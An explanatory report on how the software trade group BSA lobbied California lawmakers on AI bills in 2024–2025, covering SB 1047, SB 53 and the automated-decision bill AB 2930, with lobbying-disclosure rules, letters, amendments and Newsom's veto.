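# BSA | The Software Alliance's lobbying on California AI bills, 2024–2025

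## What BSA is and what its California lobbying filings show

BSA is a Washington-based trade group for companies that sell software to other businesses. It called itself BSA | The Software Alliance in 2024 and had returned to an older name, the Business Software Alliance, by 2025. In those two years it lobbied California lawmakers on several AI bills, including SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 1018. SB 1047 (2024) would have set safety duties for companies that train the largest AI models. AB 2930 (2024) and AB 1018 (2025) dealt with automated decision systems, meaning software that makes, or helps make, decisions about a person's job, home, credit or health care. None of the three had become law by the end of 2025. BSA's positions on the bills changed over time, and it began by conditionally supporting AB 2930 and welcoming the introduction of AB 1018.

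### The members and what they want from AI law

The U.S. Senate's lobbying database describes BSA as the global trade association of the enterprise software industry. Enterprise software is software that organisations buy, usually by subscription, to run their operations. Workday sells payroll and hiring systems, Salesforce sells systems for tracking customers, and Microsoft sells office programs and cloud computing. An employer may use Workday's product to sort applications from people who have never heard of the company.

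BSA (2024) listed 39 members, including Microsoft, Workday, Salesforce, IBM, Oracle and Adobe, in a letter about SB 1047 to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 1 April 2024. When BSA (2024) wrote to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan about the same bill on 11 June, it listed 41, adding OpenAI and Cohere, which both build large language models. Neither list includes Google, Meta, Anthropic or Amazon. Amazon Web Services was a member by August 2025, according to *BSA Launches Campaign Targeting CA AB 1018* (Difeliciantonio, Katzenberger and Mui, 2025), and OpenAI was still a member that month, according to *BSA Criticizes CA AB 1018 for Overreach and Unnecessary Developer Burdens* (Wu, 2025).

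Neither letter gives a reason for OpenAI joining BSA, so it is unclear whether SB 1047 played a part. Its membership still matters for reading the letters, because most of the companies on the April list were unlikely to train a model large enough to fall under the bill. By June, BSA also represented OpenAI, one of the best-known companies that might train one.

BSA's approach to AI law goes back to *Confronting Bias*, its 2021 framework for helping companies look for unintended bias at every stage of an AI system's life. By April 2024 its requests were fairly settled. It wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. BSA applied the term "high-risk" mainly to systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or entry to a place open to the public. AB 2930 and AB 1018 cover much the same uses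 with the term "consequential decision", meaning a decision with a legal or similarly important effect on a person. BSA's examples of low-risk uses were organising files, filling in forms that a human later reviews, forecasting supply problems and detecting cyberattacks.

BSA did accept legal duties for the high-risk uses. Companies would run a risk management program, with policies and staff responsible for it, and carry out impact assessments. An impact assessment is a written review that the company does itself, which makes it very different from a third-party audit. As BSA described it, the company identifies a system's risks, works out how much harm they could do and documents the steps it took to reduce them. BSA pointed out that Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required such assessments for some uses of personal data.

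BSA also wanted the law to divide duties between developers, the companies that design or build AI systems, and deployers, the companies or agencies that use them, such as a bank deciding on loans. The argument is that the two know different things. A developer can describe its training data but generally cannot see how a customer uses the system after the sale, while the deployer can see the outputs, the complaints and whether a human checks the results. This is reasonable, but it also suits BSA's members, who are the developers in most of their sales. In those sales, any duty the law places on deployers falls on the customer instead of the BSA member. BSA did, however, ask for impact assessments from both developers and deployers.

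The last request concerned enforcement. If a law met the conditions on high-risk uses and roles, BSA would support "exclusive" enforcement by the state's Attorney General, which would rule out private lawsuits and enforcement by new regulators.

### How a bill moves and how groups take sides

A California bill starts in its author's chamber, the Assembly or the Senate. It goes to one or more policy committees and then usually to the Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost and can hold an expensive bill on its "suspense file". If the committees approve the bill, the whole chamber votes on it on the floor. The other chamber then repeats the process. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it.

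AB 1008, a privacy bill by Bauer-Kahan, took nineteen months to get through this process. The Assembly passed it 61 to 15 in May 2023, the Senate passed it 29 to 9 on 30 August 2024, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes 55 to 15 a day later, according to California Target Book's *AB 1008*. The governor signed it on 28 September. It could take that long because a legislative session lasts two years. A bill that carries over from the first year to the second is called a two-year bill.

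Groups mostly lobby on a bill by writing to the chair of the committee that is about to hear it, as BSA did on SB 1047. Committee staff then list supporters and opponents in the analysis that members read before the hearing. Groups can also testify, meet the author's staff, or send all members of a chamber a floor alert, a short message urging them to vote for or against the bill. Besides support and opposition, a group can take one of two conditional positions, "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". Both ask for changes, but only "oppose unless amended" means that the group opposes the bill if the changes aren't made.

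### What California makes lobbyists disclose

The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces the state's lobbying law. The FPPC's *Lobbying Rules* defines a lobbyist as someone paid to communicate directly with state officials to influence legislation or administrative action on behalf of an employer or client. A lobbying firm is a business that does this for clients. An organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm is a lobbyist employer, the category that would apply to BSA.

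Section 86100 of the Government Code requires lobbying firms, and employers with lobbyists on staff, to register with the Secretary of State. An employer that only hires outside firms does not have to register, as LegalFina's *Section § 86100* explains, but it must still keep records and file quarterly reports. These reports go into Cal-Access, the Secretary of State's public database of lobbying and campaign filings. They cover the amounts paid for lobbying and the bills and agencies lobbied, according to *The Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (California Secretary of State, 2023).

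The employer's report separates four kinds of spending: pay for in-house lobbyists, payments to lobbying firms, "activity expenses" such as meals for officials, and other payments to influence legislation. It also lists bills, but not the amount spent on each. The payment figures below all come from California Target Book, and in every case the firm worked on both SB 1047 and AB 2930.

| Client | Lobbying firm | Quarter of 2024 | Payment | Bills listed |
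|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Kahn, Soares & Conway | April–June | $14,000 | 4 |
| Thomson Reuters | Ellison Wilson Advocacy | April–June | $8,000 | 23 |
| Thomson Reuters | Ellison Wilson Advocacy | July–September | $8,000 | 19 |
| Amazon | Ballard Partners | July–September | $60,000 | 6 |
| Amazon | Ballard Partners | October–December | $60,000 | 6 |

Dividing IBM's $14,000 by the four bills it listed would not give a meaningful figure for its spending on SB 1047. Thomson Reuters paid the same $8,000 when its list shrank from 23 bills to 19. Amazon paid Ballard another $60,000 in the last quarter and listed the same six bills, although the governor had already signed one of them, AB 1008, in September. These payments look like flat retainers, which buy a firm's services for the quarter regardless of which bills are moving. An entry with only one bill comes closer to a price. The American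 Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group for insurers, paid Capitol Advocacy $37,251 in the third quarter of 2024 for work on AB 1008 alone.

The same bill number can refer to different subjects over time. In 2023, the groups lobbying on AB 1008 included water districts, solar companies and a realtors' association, and several mentioned the western Joshua tree. The bill became a privacy measure only after its author amended it in June 2024. Bill numbers also restart each session, and California Target Book warns that Cal-Access does not mark which session a filing refers to.

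State law treats money spent on urging other people to contact officials as a payment to influence legislation, so a lobbyist employer must report what it spends on an advertisement that tells the public to call their senator. In 2026 the FPPC advised that once an organisation qualifies as a lobbyist employer, it must report all "other payments to influence" unless a specific exception applies. The reported total therefore includes the advertising money, but the report does not show which side the advertisement took.

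Lawmakers have tried to change this. SB 459, from the 2021–2022 session, proposed requiring filers to disclose the position an issue advertisement advocates and to give more detail about lobbying in the last 60 days before the legislature adjourns. According to LegiPlex's summary, the bill's core reporting duties depend on the Secretary of State certifying a new online filing system. Section 86119 of the state's code covers issue lobbying advertisements, but FPPC's *2025 Appendix VI* (2025) lists it among the provisions awaiting that certification. California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System Project Updates* show that the replacement of Cal-Access was still under way in November 2026. None of these requirements applied when BSA bought online advertisements against AB 1018 in August 2025.

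### BSA's own spending

BSA's reported payments for the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, the lobbying firms it paid, and the AI bills it listed remain unconfirmed, so any dollar figure would be a guess. These details could be checked in Cal-Access, but the database is awkward to use in bulk because it comes as a single file of more than four gigabytes, according to the programmer jeremiak's *Lobbyist employers from Cal-Access*. *Lobbyist employers from Cal-Access* also provides a script that extracts each employer's quarterly spending and the bills it lobbied on.

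Yarelie Magallon, who spoke for BSA at most of its hearings in 2026, had testified in 2025 for the California Travel Association and the Western Car Wash Association, according to CalMatters' *Yarelie Magallon*. With such varied clients, she is probably a contract lobbyist, which would mean that BSA was paying for outside help by 2026. This doesn't show whom BSA paid in 2024 and 2025.

Any BSA total would leave out what its members spent on their own. IBM was a BSA member when it made the payment in the table. Such spending can be large. Amazon, whose cloud business was a member by August 2025, paid four firms a total of about $192,000 in the third quarter of 2024, and all four listed both SB 1047 and AB 2930 along with other bills.

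Adding members' totals to BSA's would overstate spending, because some money is reported twice. LAist gives the example of $7 million that Google paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group. Google reports the money when it pays CCIA, and CCIA reports it again when it spends it on lobbying or grassroots organising. Comparing BSA's total with that of CCIA, the natural group for comparison, would show little about AI lobbying because CCIA lists so many bills. It listed 33 in the second quarter of 2024 and 25 in the third, including SB 1047 and AB 2930 both times.

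### Testimony, and a misleading score

CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics, records who speaks at legislative hearings. Its page *Business Software Alliance* lists eleven appearances by the group. In the latest ten, from 6 May 2025 to 30 June 2026, BSA's representatives spoke on bills such as AB 412, about copyrighted material in AI training data, and SB 947, about automated decisions in employment. None of the ten concerned SB 1047, AB 2930 or AB 1018.

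The list runs from newest to oldest, so the eleventh appearance took place on or before 6 May 2025, and it could still concern one of the three. The page uses the group's newer name, and all the bills on which CalMatters records a position there come from the 2025–2026 session, although BSA wrote at least two letters about SB 1047 in 2024. Its earlier record may well be listed under its older name, BSA | The Software Alliance. It is therefore plausible but unproven that BSA lobbied on the 2024 bills mainly by letter.

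The record on AB 1018 is a little firmer. Nobody spoke for BSA at a hearing between 7 May 2025 and 20 April 2026, a period that includes the summer when the Senate took up the bill. But BSA did not rely on letters alone. *California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Responds to BSA Campaign Against AB 1018* (Difeliciantonio, Mui and Katzenberger, 2025) described lobbying in person in Sacramento. A month later, *BSA Discusses Engagement on California AB 1018* (Katzenberger, Difeliciantonio and Mui, 2025) reported that industry representatives had met with the bill author's office. BSA seems to have done most of its work on this bill outside public hearings.

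The same CalMatters page accurately lists BSA's "last recorded position" on AB 1018 as "Against", but that entry doesn't show that BSA had welcomed the bill's introduction.

CalMatters has also calculated a success rate for organisations that lobby. According to LAist, the rate compares a group's public positions on bills in the 2023–2024 session with the bills' final outcomes. It is higher when bills the group supported became law and bills it opposed did not. It does not show whether the group caused those outcomes. When a bill with dozens of opponents fails, the rate rises for all of them, including a group that sent a single letter. A group can also raise its rate by opposing bills that were going to fail anyway.

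Comparing final positions with final outcomes can also miss influence over amendments, which a conditional position is meant to secure. The California Land Title Association reported opposing AB 1008 in the second quarter of 2024 and being neutral on it in the third, when the bill passed. If the association dropped its opposition because the bill was amended, it had influence that this comparison would not show.

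## SB 1047: BSA's objections to regulating the largest AI models

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to reduce the risk of a very large AI model causing a catastrophe. The bill applied to "covered models", with a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, used in training. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), Wiener believed the largest models so far had used about a tenth of that. The March version also covered models with similar performance. By June, a cost test had replaced the performance test, so a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train.

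The developer of such a model would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and test it for dangerous abilities. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or harm on a similar scale, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

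### Uses or models

BSA mainly objected that the bill regulated a type of model instead of how people use it. BSA told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 1 April that a covered model might one day run in a hospital or help someone write a recipe, and that these uses need different precautions. It wanted a bill about high-risk uses, like AB 2930, which it conditionally supported at the time.

This argument works well for discrimination, because a biased model does far more damage when it screens tenants than when it suggests recipes. It works much less well for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants a model's help with a nerve agent is not deciding anyone's eligibility and would ignore a requirement to write an impact assessment. BSA does not explain in either of its letters how rules on high-risk uses would stop that person.

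The computing threshold had a weakness. Wiener justified the threshold by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used in training. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied, in a letter of 26 March that CCIA (2024) published, that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) conceded much of this in June. Its staff wrote that models above 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that a model a tenth of that size might one day be dangerous. Their answer was to let a new state agency revise the threshold from 2027. But the weakness is a reason to find a better measure of what models can do and keep regulating them.

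In a letter to Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan on 11 June, BSA added that the bill's requirements "far exceed" those of the EU AI Act. It also pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. Both the Act and the order single out models by computing power. The order used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047. The EU threshold, which BSA called "similar", is 10^25, ten times lower, so it covers more models. The comparison supports BSA's complaint that California was asking too much of each developer, but not its complaint that California was regulating models at all.

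### From the April letter to the June letter

In its April letter, BSA mostly asked for a different bill and spent about a page on risk management and impact assessments. In its June letter, it dropped that material and addressed SB 1047's duties one at a time. It also took a harsher tone, warning that the bill risked "stifling, if not eliminating" the development of frontier models (the most advanced ones) in California. OpenAI appeared on BSA's member list between the two letters, but there is no evidence that this caused the change.

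BSA's April letter misread the bill on one point. The bill required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. BSA wrote that this precluded the training a developer would use to assess the risks. The Chamber's coalition made the same charge, and Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied that a developer that could not rule out danger could still train the model if it put safeguards in place first. Training had to wait only if an unreasonable risk remained.

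By June the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", and BSA had a better argument. To qualify, a developer had to give reasonable assurance before training a model that it would have no hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it. BSA doubted that any covered model could qualify. The Assembly committee's staff also found it confusing to require this assurance before training, but their solution was to abolish the exemption. That removed the ambiguity by putting every covered model under the full set of duties, which BSA did not want.

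In both letters, BSA objected that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting an "AI safety incident" and that the term was too vague. In June it gave the example of a clerical error that briefly gives an employee access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the employee changes nothing. BSA thought the developer would have to report this. A week later, the Assembly committee proposed text that counted an incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", which would probably exclude a harmless error like this one. The committee kept the 72-hour deadline that BSA had objected to.

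BSA also objected to requiring a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. It thought criminal liability was disproportionate when the requirements were so unclear. The risk to an honest officer was smaller than this suggests, since perjury requires a knowingly false statement. Each certificate would also have had to assess how the safety protocol might fall short, and BSA feared that this would give attackers instructions. The developer would have sent the assessment to the state, so the danger would have come mainly from a leak or careless publication.

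SB 1047 originally called for a new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. BSA pointed out that the department mostly handles the state government's own technology and has little experience regulating companies. An Assembly committee moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board. It also gave the division more powers, including revising the computing threshold and accrediting the third-party auditors that developers would have to hire from 2028.

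Supporters generally answered the "unworkable" objection by saying that the companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required. Microsoft and OpenAI, both BSA members by June, were among seven companies that told the White House in 2023 that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. This reply is good on testing but weaker on deadlines and penalties, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise doesn't risk a penalty of 30 percent of a model's cost.

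BSA got some of what it asked for. In April it asked to cut the words "or otherwise has responsibility for" from the definition of a developer, and the Assembly committee's rewrite removed them, though the rewrite's stated aim was to close loopholes. The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and its copies, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-source model. Amendments before BSA's June letter made an exception for such models, which BSA fully supported and asked lawmakers to keep. The Chamber called the exception's wording "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The committee then replaced it with a simpler rule that developers need only be able to shut down copies they control.

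### When a customer modifies the model

The hardest disagreement was over derivative models, which other people make from a covered model. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a covered model, meaning they train it further, on data about biological weapons, and someone then uses the result to cause mass casualties. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which urged members to vote no in August, used a similar case.

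BSA argued that the customer could prevent harm from a derivative model. It wrote that the original developer "is not situated to assess the risks of later derivative models" because those risks depend on how the customer deploys the model and what precautions the customer takes.

The bill's supporters would point to what the developer had to do before releasing a model. Under the June text, the developer had to check whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, build in reasonable safeguards that also covered derivatives, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. It could do part of this by having experts fine-tune the model for dangerous purposes before release and testing the result. Wiener told the committee that developers had to mitigate such risks, "not to eliminate them", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer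 Protection* (2024). BSA's letter described the duty in one place as a "guarantee" about what others would do, but elsewhere gave the bill's actual standard, "reasonable assurance".

Who is right depends a lot on the customer. If it is a careless business, BSA has a good case, since the business chose the data and knows what the product is for. If the customer wants to cause harm, it will take no precautions, and the developer may be the only party able and willing to stop it. Access also matters, because a developer that hosts the fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the data and cut the customer off. If the customer downloaded an open-source model, the developer's last chance to prevent harm was when it decided whether to release the model. BSA's claim that developers have "no control" over later uses is true of downloaded models after release, but much less true of hosted ones.

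Under the bill, responsibility passed to customers only if they fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which made them the developers of a new covered model. The best evidence for BSA's objection comes from staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which favored the bill. They showed that fine-tuning would rarely reach this threshold. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Yet OpenAI said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data, while the threshold was almost a third of the computation in the smallest covered training run. The original developer would therefore have been responsible for nearly every fine-tuned version,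 and the staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could vouch for them all.

### Did BSA formally oppose the bill?

BSA opposed SB 1047 unless it was amended, though neither of its letters contains the word "oppose". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists BSA on neither side, but staff completed it on 29 March, three days before BSA wrote. The first clear record of BSA's position is the Assembly committee's analysis for its hearing on 18 June, which lists 19 organisations in opposition and puts BSA, with California Life Sciences, under "Oppose Unless Amended". At the hearing, BSA's representative Abigail Wilson said only that it was "respectfully opposed unless amended", as CalMatters recorded, so BSA's lobbying on the 2024 bills went beyond letters.

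BSA did not sign the main coalition letters. Eight groups signed the California Chamber of Commerce's letter of 26 March, including the Software and Information Industry Association, a separate trade group in a similar field, but not BSA. BSA was also not among the fourteen groups that signed the veto request the Chamber sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 6 September (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), or the signatories named in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which announced a separate letter. The Chamber's August floor alert was written on behalf of "above organizations" that its text does not name, so it is uncertain whether BSA joined that one.

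BSA (2024) called SB 1047 "complex and unworkable" in a post on 17 September, when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. The post thanked the governor for his "careful consideration" and did not ask for a veto. BSA may have asked for one privately or in another letter, but the public evidence suggests that it wanted changes to the bill. The Chamber, by contrast, told Newsom that no amendment could fix it.

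### The August amendments, the votes and the veto

The bill advanced easily until August. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and the Assembly's Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists two further rounds of amendments, on 19 and 22 August.

The amendments met several of BSA's objections. They removed the penalty of perjury and changed the timing of the duties tied to training, and even the California Chamber of Commerce's floor alert acknowledged both as improvements. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the familiar standard from negligence law, and removed the Frontier Model Division, which the Chamber had attacked in March but did not mention in September. Under the final bill, developers would have submitted their safety plans to the Attorney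 General, according to KQED. But the bill still defined covered models by computing power and cost, and the Chamber still complained that developers would be responsible for models that others built from theirs. BSA's two broadest objections, on regulating models and on derivatives, were therefore largely unmet.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. The official count may differ, because Assembly members can add their votes after the result. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

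Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" but objected that it ignored whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments" or "involves critical decision-making", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He added that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is very close to BSA's argument about hospitals and recipes, and has the same gap on weapons. It also resembles the Chamber's March letter, which complained that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Several groups had been making the point for months, so the resemblance doesn't show whose letter, if anyone's, persuaded him. Newsom also announced that he would work with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others to analyze where frontier models were heading.

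### SB 53

In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly required developers to disclose their safety practices. BSA (2025) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 21 August under a heading that contained the word "OPPOSE", this time with no condition attached. The table compares SB 1047, as the Assembly committee amended it in June 2024, with SB 53 as BSA described it.

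| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing power | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the state | Published on the developer's website |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Third-party audits | From 2028 | From 2030 |
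| Reports go to | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |

SB 53 left out much of what BSA had criticised in 2024, and in its letter on the bill BSA raised no objection about perjury, shutdowns, derivative models or a new agency. It did repeat that the bill would create an "extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime", and it found the 15-day reporting deadline unreasonable, as it had the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047. It also reused its clerical-error example, including the terms "covered model" and "AI safety incident" from the old bill. The example was stronger against SB 53, because the definition BSA quoted from that bill counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not it raised the risk of harm.

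Some of the objections were new. BSA argued that published protocols could give bad actors a roadmap. It also called mandatory audits premature, because AI auditing had no agreed standards and auditors might need access to trade secrets or personal data. BSA preferred internal impact assessments. These points may partly explain its firmer stance, but BSA had moved from conditional to outright opposition even though the bill had become milder.

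Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Like SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier, it covered models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of how customers used them.

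## AB 2930: from conditional support to conditional opposition

AB 2930 was much closer to the AI law BSA wanted than SB 1047 was. It regulated automated decision systems, which it called "automated decision tools", regardless of the size of the underlying model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 15 February 2024. Her similar bill from 2023, AB 331, had passed two policy committees before the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it.

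AB 331 would have let people sue companies that broke its rules and required companies to send their impact assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department. AB 2930 would have let only public lawyers sue and required companies to hand over an assessment only when the department asked, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024). Business groups had objected to the right to sue in AB 331, according to He's *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (2024).

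### What each side of a sale had to do

If a software company sold an employer a tool that scores job applicants, AB 2930 would have required the company, as the developer, to write an annual impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its outputs, the data it processes and any harm it might do to people of a particular race, sex or age, or in another protected group. The company would also have had to tell the employer about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, the type of data used to train it and how the company had evaluated it.

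The employer, as the deployer, would have had to write its own yearly assessment and tell applicants about the tool before or when using it. If the tool alone made the decision, applicants could have asked for a different process, which the employer would have had to provide if "technically feasible". Both companies would have needed a governance program, with at least one employee in charge of managing the risk of discrimination. Deployers with fewer than 25 employees would not have had to write assessments unless their tools affected more than 999 people a year.

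The bill also banned deployers from using discriminatory tools, with a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation. Refusing to hand over an assessment could cost up to $10,000. The bill did not require third-party audits.

### Workday's text and the "controlling factor" dispute

Workday vice president Chandler Morse said in Bauer-Kahan's press release that the company was "pleased to have contributed" to the bill. Workday was promoting similar text elsewhere. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential draft of Workday's model bill with state legislation and found closely matching language in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. The draft had circulated widely, so its text could have reached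 those two states through other lawmakers.

The most disputed part of AB 2930 limited which tools it covered. A tool counted only if it was specifically designed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in one. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that this was "a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could say that its staff made the decisions and the tool only advised them. With no outside auditor to check, the employer could then skip the assessment and never tell applicants about the tool.

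In a letter, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), fifteen worker, consumer and civil rights groups added that a developer could escape the bill with a disclaimer that its tool "is not designed to be a controlling factor in any decision". They pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which covers only tools with a dominant effect on a decision. Researchers had found that few companies there carried out the required audits or disclosures. The law's narrow coverage may explain this, but so could weak enforcement.

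Workday defended the phrase, telling The Record that the law should treat a decision controlled by AI differently from one where "an informed human is in the loop" and accountable for the result. Workday had a lot at stake in the definition. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing the company, alleging that its software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of bias. Workday said the lawsuit had no merit.

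### BSA's letter of 9 April

BSA (2024) wrote to Bauer-Kahan on 9 April that her bill "aligns well" with its framework for managing AI bias. It supported separate duties for developers and deployers, impact assessments by both, and governance programs. It did not ask her to change "controlling factor" and used the phrase itself to describe the kind of tool the bill should cover, contrasting a tool that is a controlling factor in hiring with one that schedules shifts for fast food workers.

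BSA mainly wanted a narrower definition of "consequential decision". The bill covered decisions that had a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on someone's life and related to "the impact of, or the cost, terms, or availability of" things such as housing, work and health care. BSA gave the example of software that helps schedule medical appointments but does not decide whether a patient gets treatment. An appointment time "relates to" the "availability" of health care, so BSA feared that the clinic and the software company would have to assess the software like a tool that decides who gets surgery.

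The example is less clear-cut than BSA suggested, because the bill applied only if the decision also had a significant effect on the patient. Moving a routine check-up from Tuesday to Thursday would not, so the bill probably would not have covered it. But a scheduling tool that repeatedly puts certain patients at the back of the queue for a cancer scan could do serious harm, so it would be reasonable to require the clinic to check it for bias.

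BSA proposed covering only decisions that determine "eligibility for" a service and result in its "provision or denial". This would clearly exclude the routine appointment, but probably also the delayed cancer scan, since the patient eventually gets one. The gap would be bigger in lending. If a bank's software approves a mortgage but charges the borrower more because of bias, the bank has not denied the loan. The bill covered this with the words "cost" and "terms", which BSA wanted to remove.

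BSA also asked Bauer-Kahan to drop task allocation, such as assigning shifts, from the examples of employment decisions. The Consumer Reports letter called for removing management of existing workers too, but for a different reason. It said such management needed separate rules, written with unions, that dealt with more than discrimination.

Some of BSA's smaller requests were well founded. The bill would have required developers to summarise the personal data their tools processed, but often only the customer can see that data. BSA suggested that developers describe the training data instead. It also pointed out that a bank can't easily test a lending tool for genetic discrimination if it has no genetic data on its customers, and wanted assessments to depend on the data a company has access to. But a company could then avoid finding discrimination by not collecting the data that would reveal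 it.

BSA asked, as it usually did, that only the Attorney General enforce the bill. The bill also let district attorneys, county counsels, city attorneys and some city prosecutors sue, and BSA expected them to interpret it in conflicting ways. A single enforcer would be more consistent, but one office would then have to oversee hiring, lending, housing and health care across the state. The consumer and worker groups argued that even all these offices together lacked the resources to enforce it.

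BSA asked for two years between the governor's signature and the date the law took effect. The bill required the first assessments by 1 January 2026, at most about fifteen months after a signature in September 2024. BSA also asked for the deadline for giving an assessment to the Civil Rights Department to be 30 days rather than seven.

### A recruiter and a ranked list

The Assembly privacy committee took up the bill on 16 April. Its analysis listed BSA under "support if amended", with Consumer Reports, the California Nurses Association and the service workers' union SEIU California. BSA mostly wanted the bill to do less, while these groups mostly wanted it to do more. Microsoft and Workday supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it and had signed a letter with 19 other groups, published as CCIA's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated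 Decision Tools* (2024).

Bauer-Kahan then offered amendments that replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said she wanted to cover tools that influence a decision without determining it, but not tools whose influence is too minor to change the result. By 24 June, the bill defined a substantial factor as one "capable of altering the outcome" of the decision process, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024).

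The difference matters a lot for a hiring tool that ranks applicants. If 200 people apply for a job and the recruiter interviews the ten with the highest scores without opening the other 190 applications, the employer can say that the recruiter chose the new employee and the ranking was only advice. That argument might work under "controlling factor", even though the tool in effect rejected 190 people, but it would fail under "substantial factor" because the ranking affects who can get the job.

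If the recruiter instead reads all 200 applications and looks at the scores only afterwards, to check her shortlist, the tool does not control her decision. But a high score might make her reconsider someone she had left out, so the tool is still "capable of altering the outcome" and the employer has the same duties to assess it and notify applicants. A tool that only emails invitations to the people she has chosen would not be covered.

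Supporters of the change could point to the first recruiter, because outsiders can rarely tell how carefully a recruiter reads applications. A rule that depends on this lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. The groups in the Consumer Reports letter also argued that civil rights law already covers decisions that an illegal factor merely influenced. They had asked for "contributing factor", which sounds weaker than "substantial", but the June definition gave them most of what they wanted. Consumer Reports listed that definition among the improvements when it moved to full support.

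The companies have a better case with the second recruiter, because she does what Workday wanted the law to reward and her employer still has to do the paperwork. The business coalition thought even the original wording went too far, because a tool could be "a" controlling factor among several while a person made the final decision. The coalition suggested that a business might fall under the bill by using calendar software to check whether it could offer someone an interview.

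Under the new wording, applicants could ask for a different process only if the decision rested solely on the tool's output. Supporters have the stronger argument about tools that screen people out before anyone reads their applications. But "capable of altering the outcome" is so broad that it would cover almost any score a recruiter sees before deciding.

Another change may have mattered as much to software companies. By 24 June, the definition of an automated decision tool was no longer limited to tools specifically designed, marketed or modified for consequential decisions. If a recruiter used a general-purpose chatbot to sort résumés, the chatbot might count as an automated decision tool, and its maker could then have a developer's duties for a use it had never advertised.

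### The companies' support fades

| Date in 2024 | BSA | Workday | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April, Assembly committee analysis | Support if amended | Support | Support |
| 2 July, Senate committee analysis | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 27 August, BSA statement | Oppose unless amended | – | – |
| 28 August, positions in the last Senate floor analysis | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

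The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 14 on 21 May. BSA (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 June. *BSA Raises Concerns About Workability of California AB 2930* (Culhane, 2024) quotes BSA as saying that recent changes "conflate the roles of different actors in the AI value chain". The quoted sentence does not identify the changes, but one of the April amendments fits the complaint. It banned developers from supplying a tool that "results in" discrimination, although the result depends partly on how the customer uses the tool.

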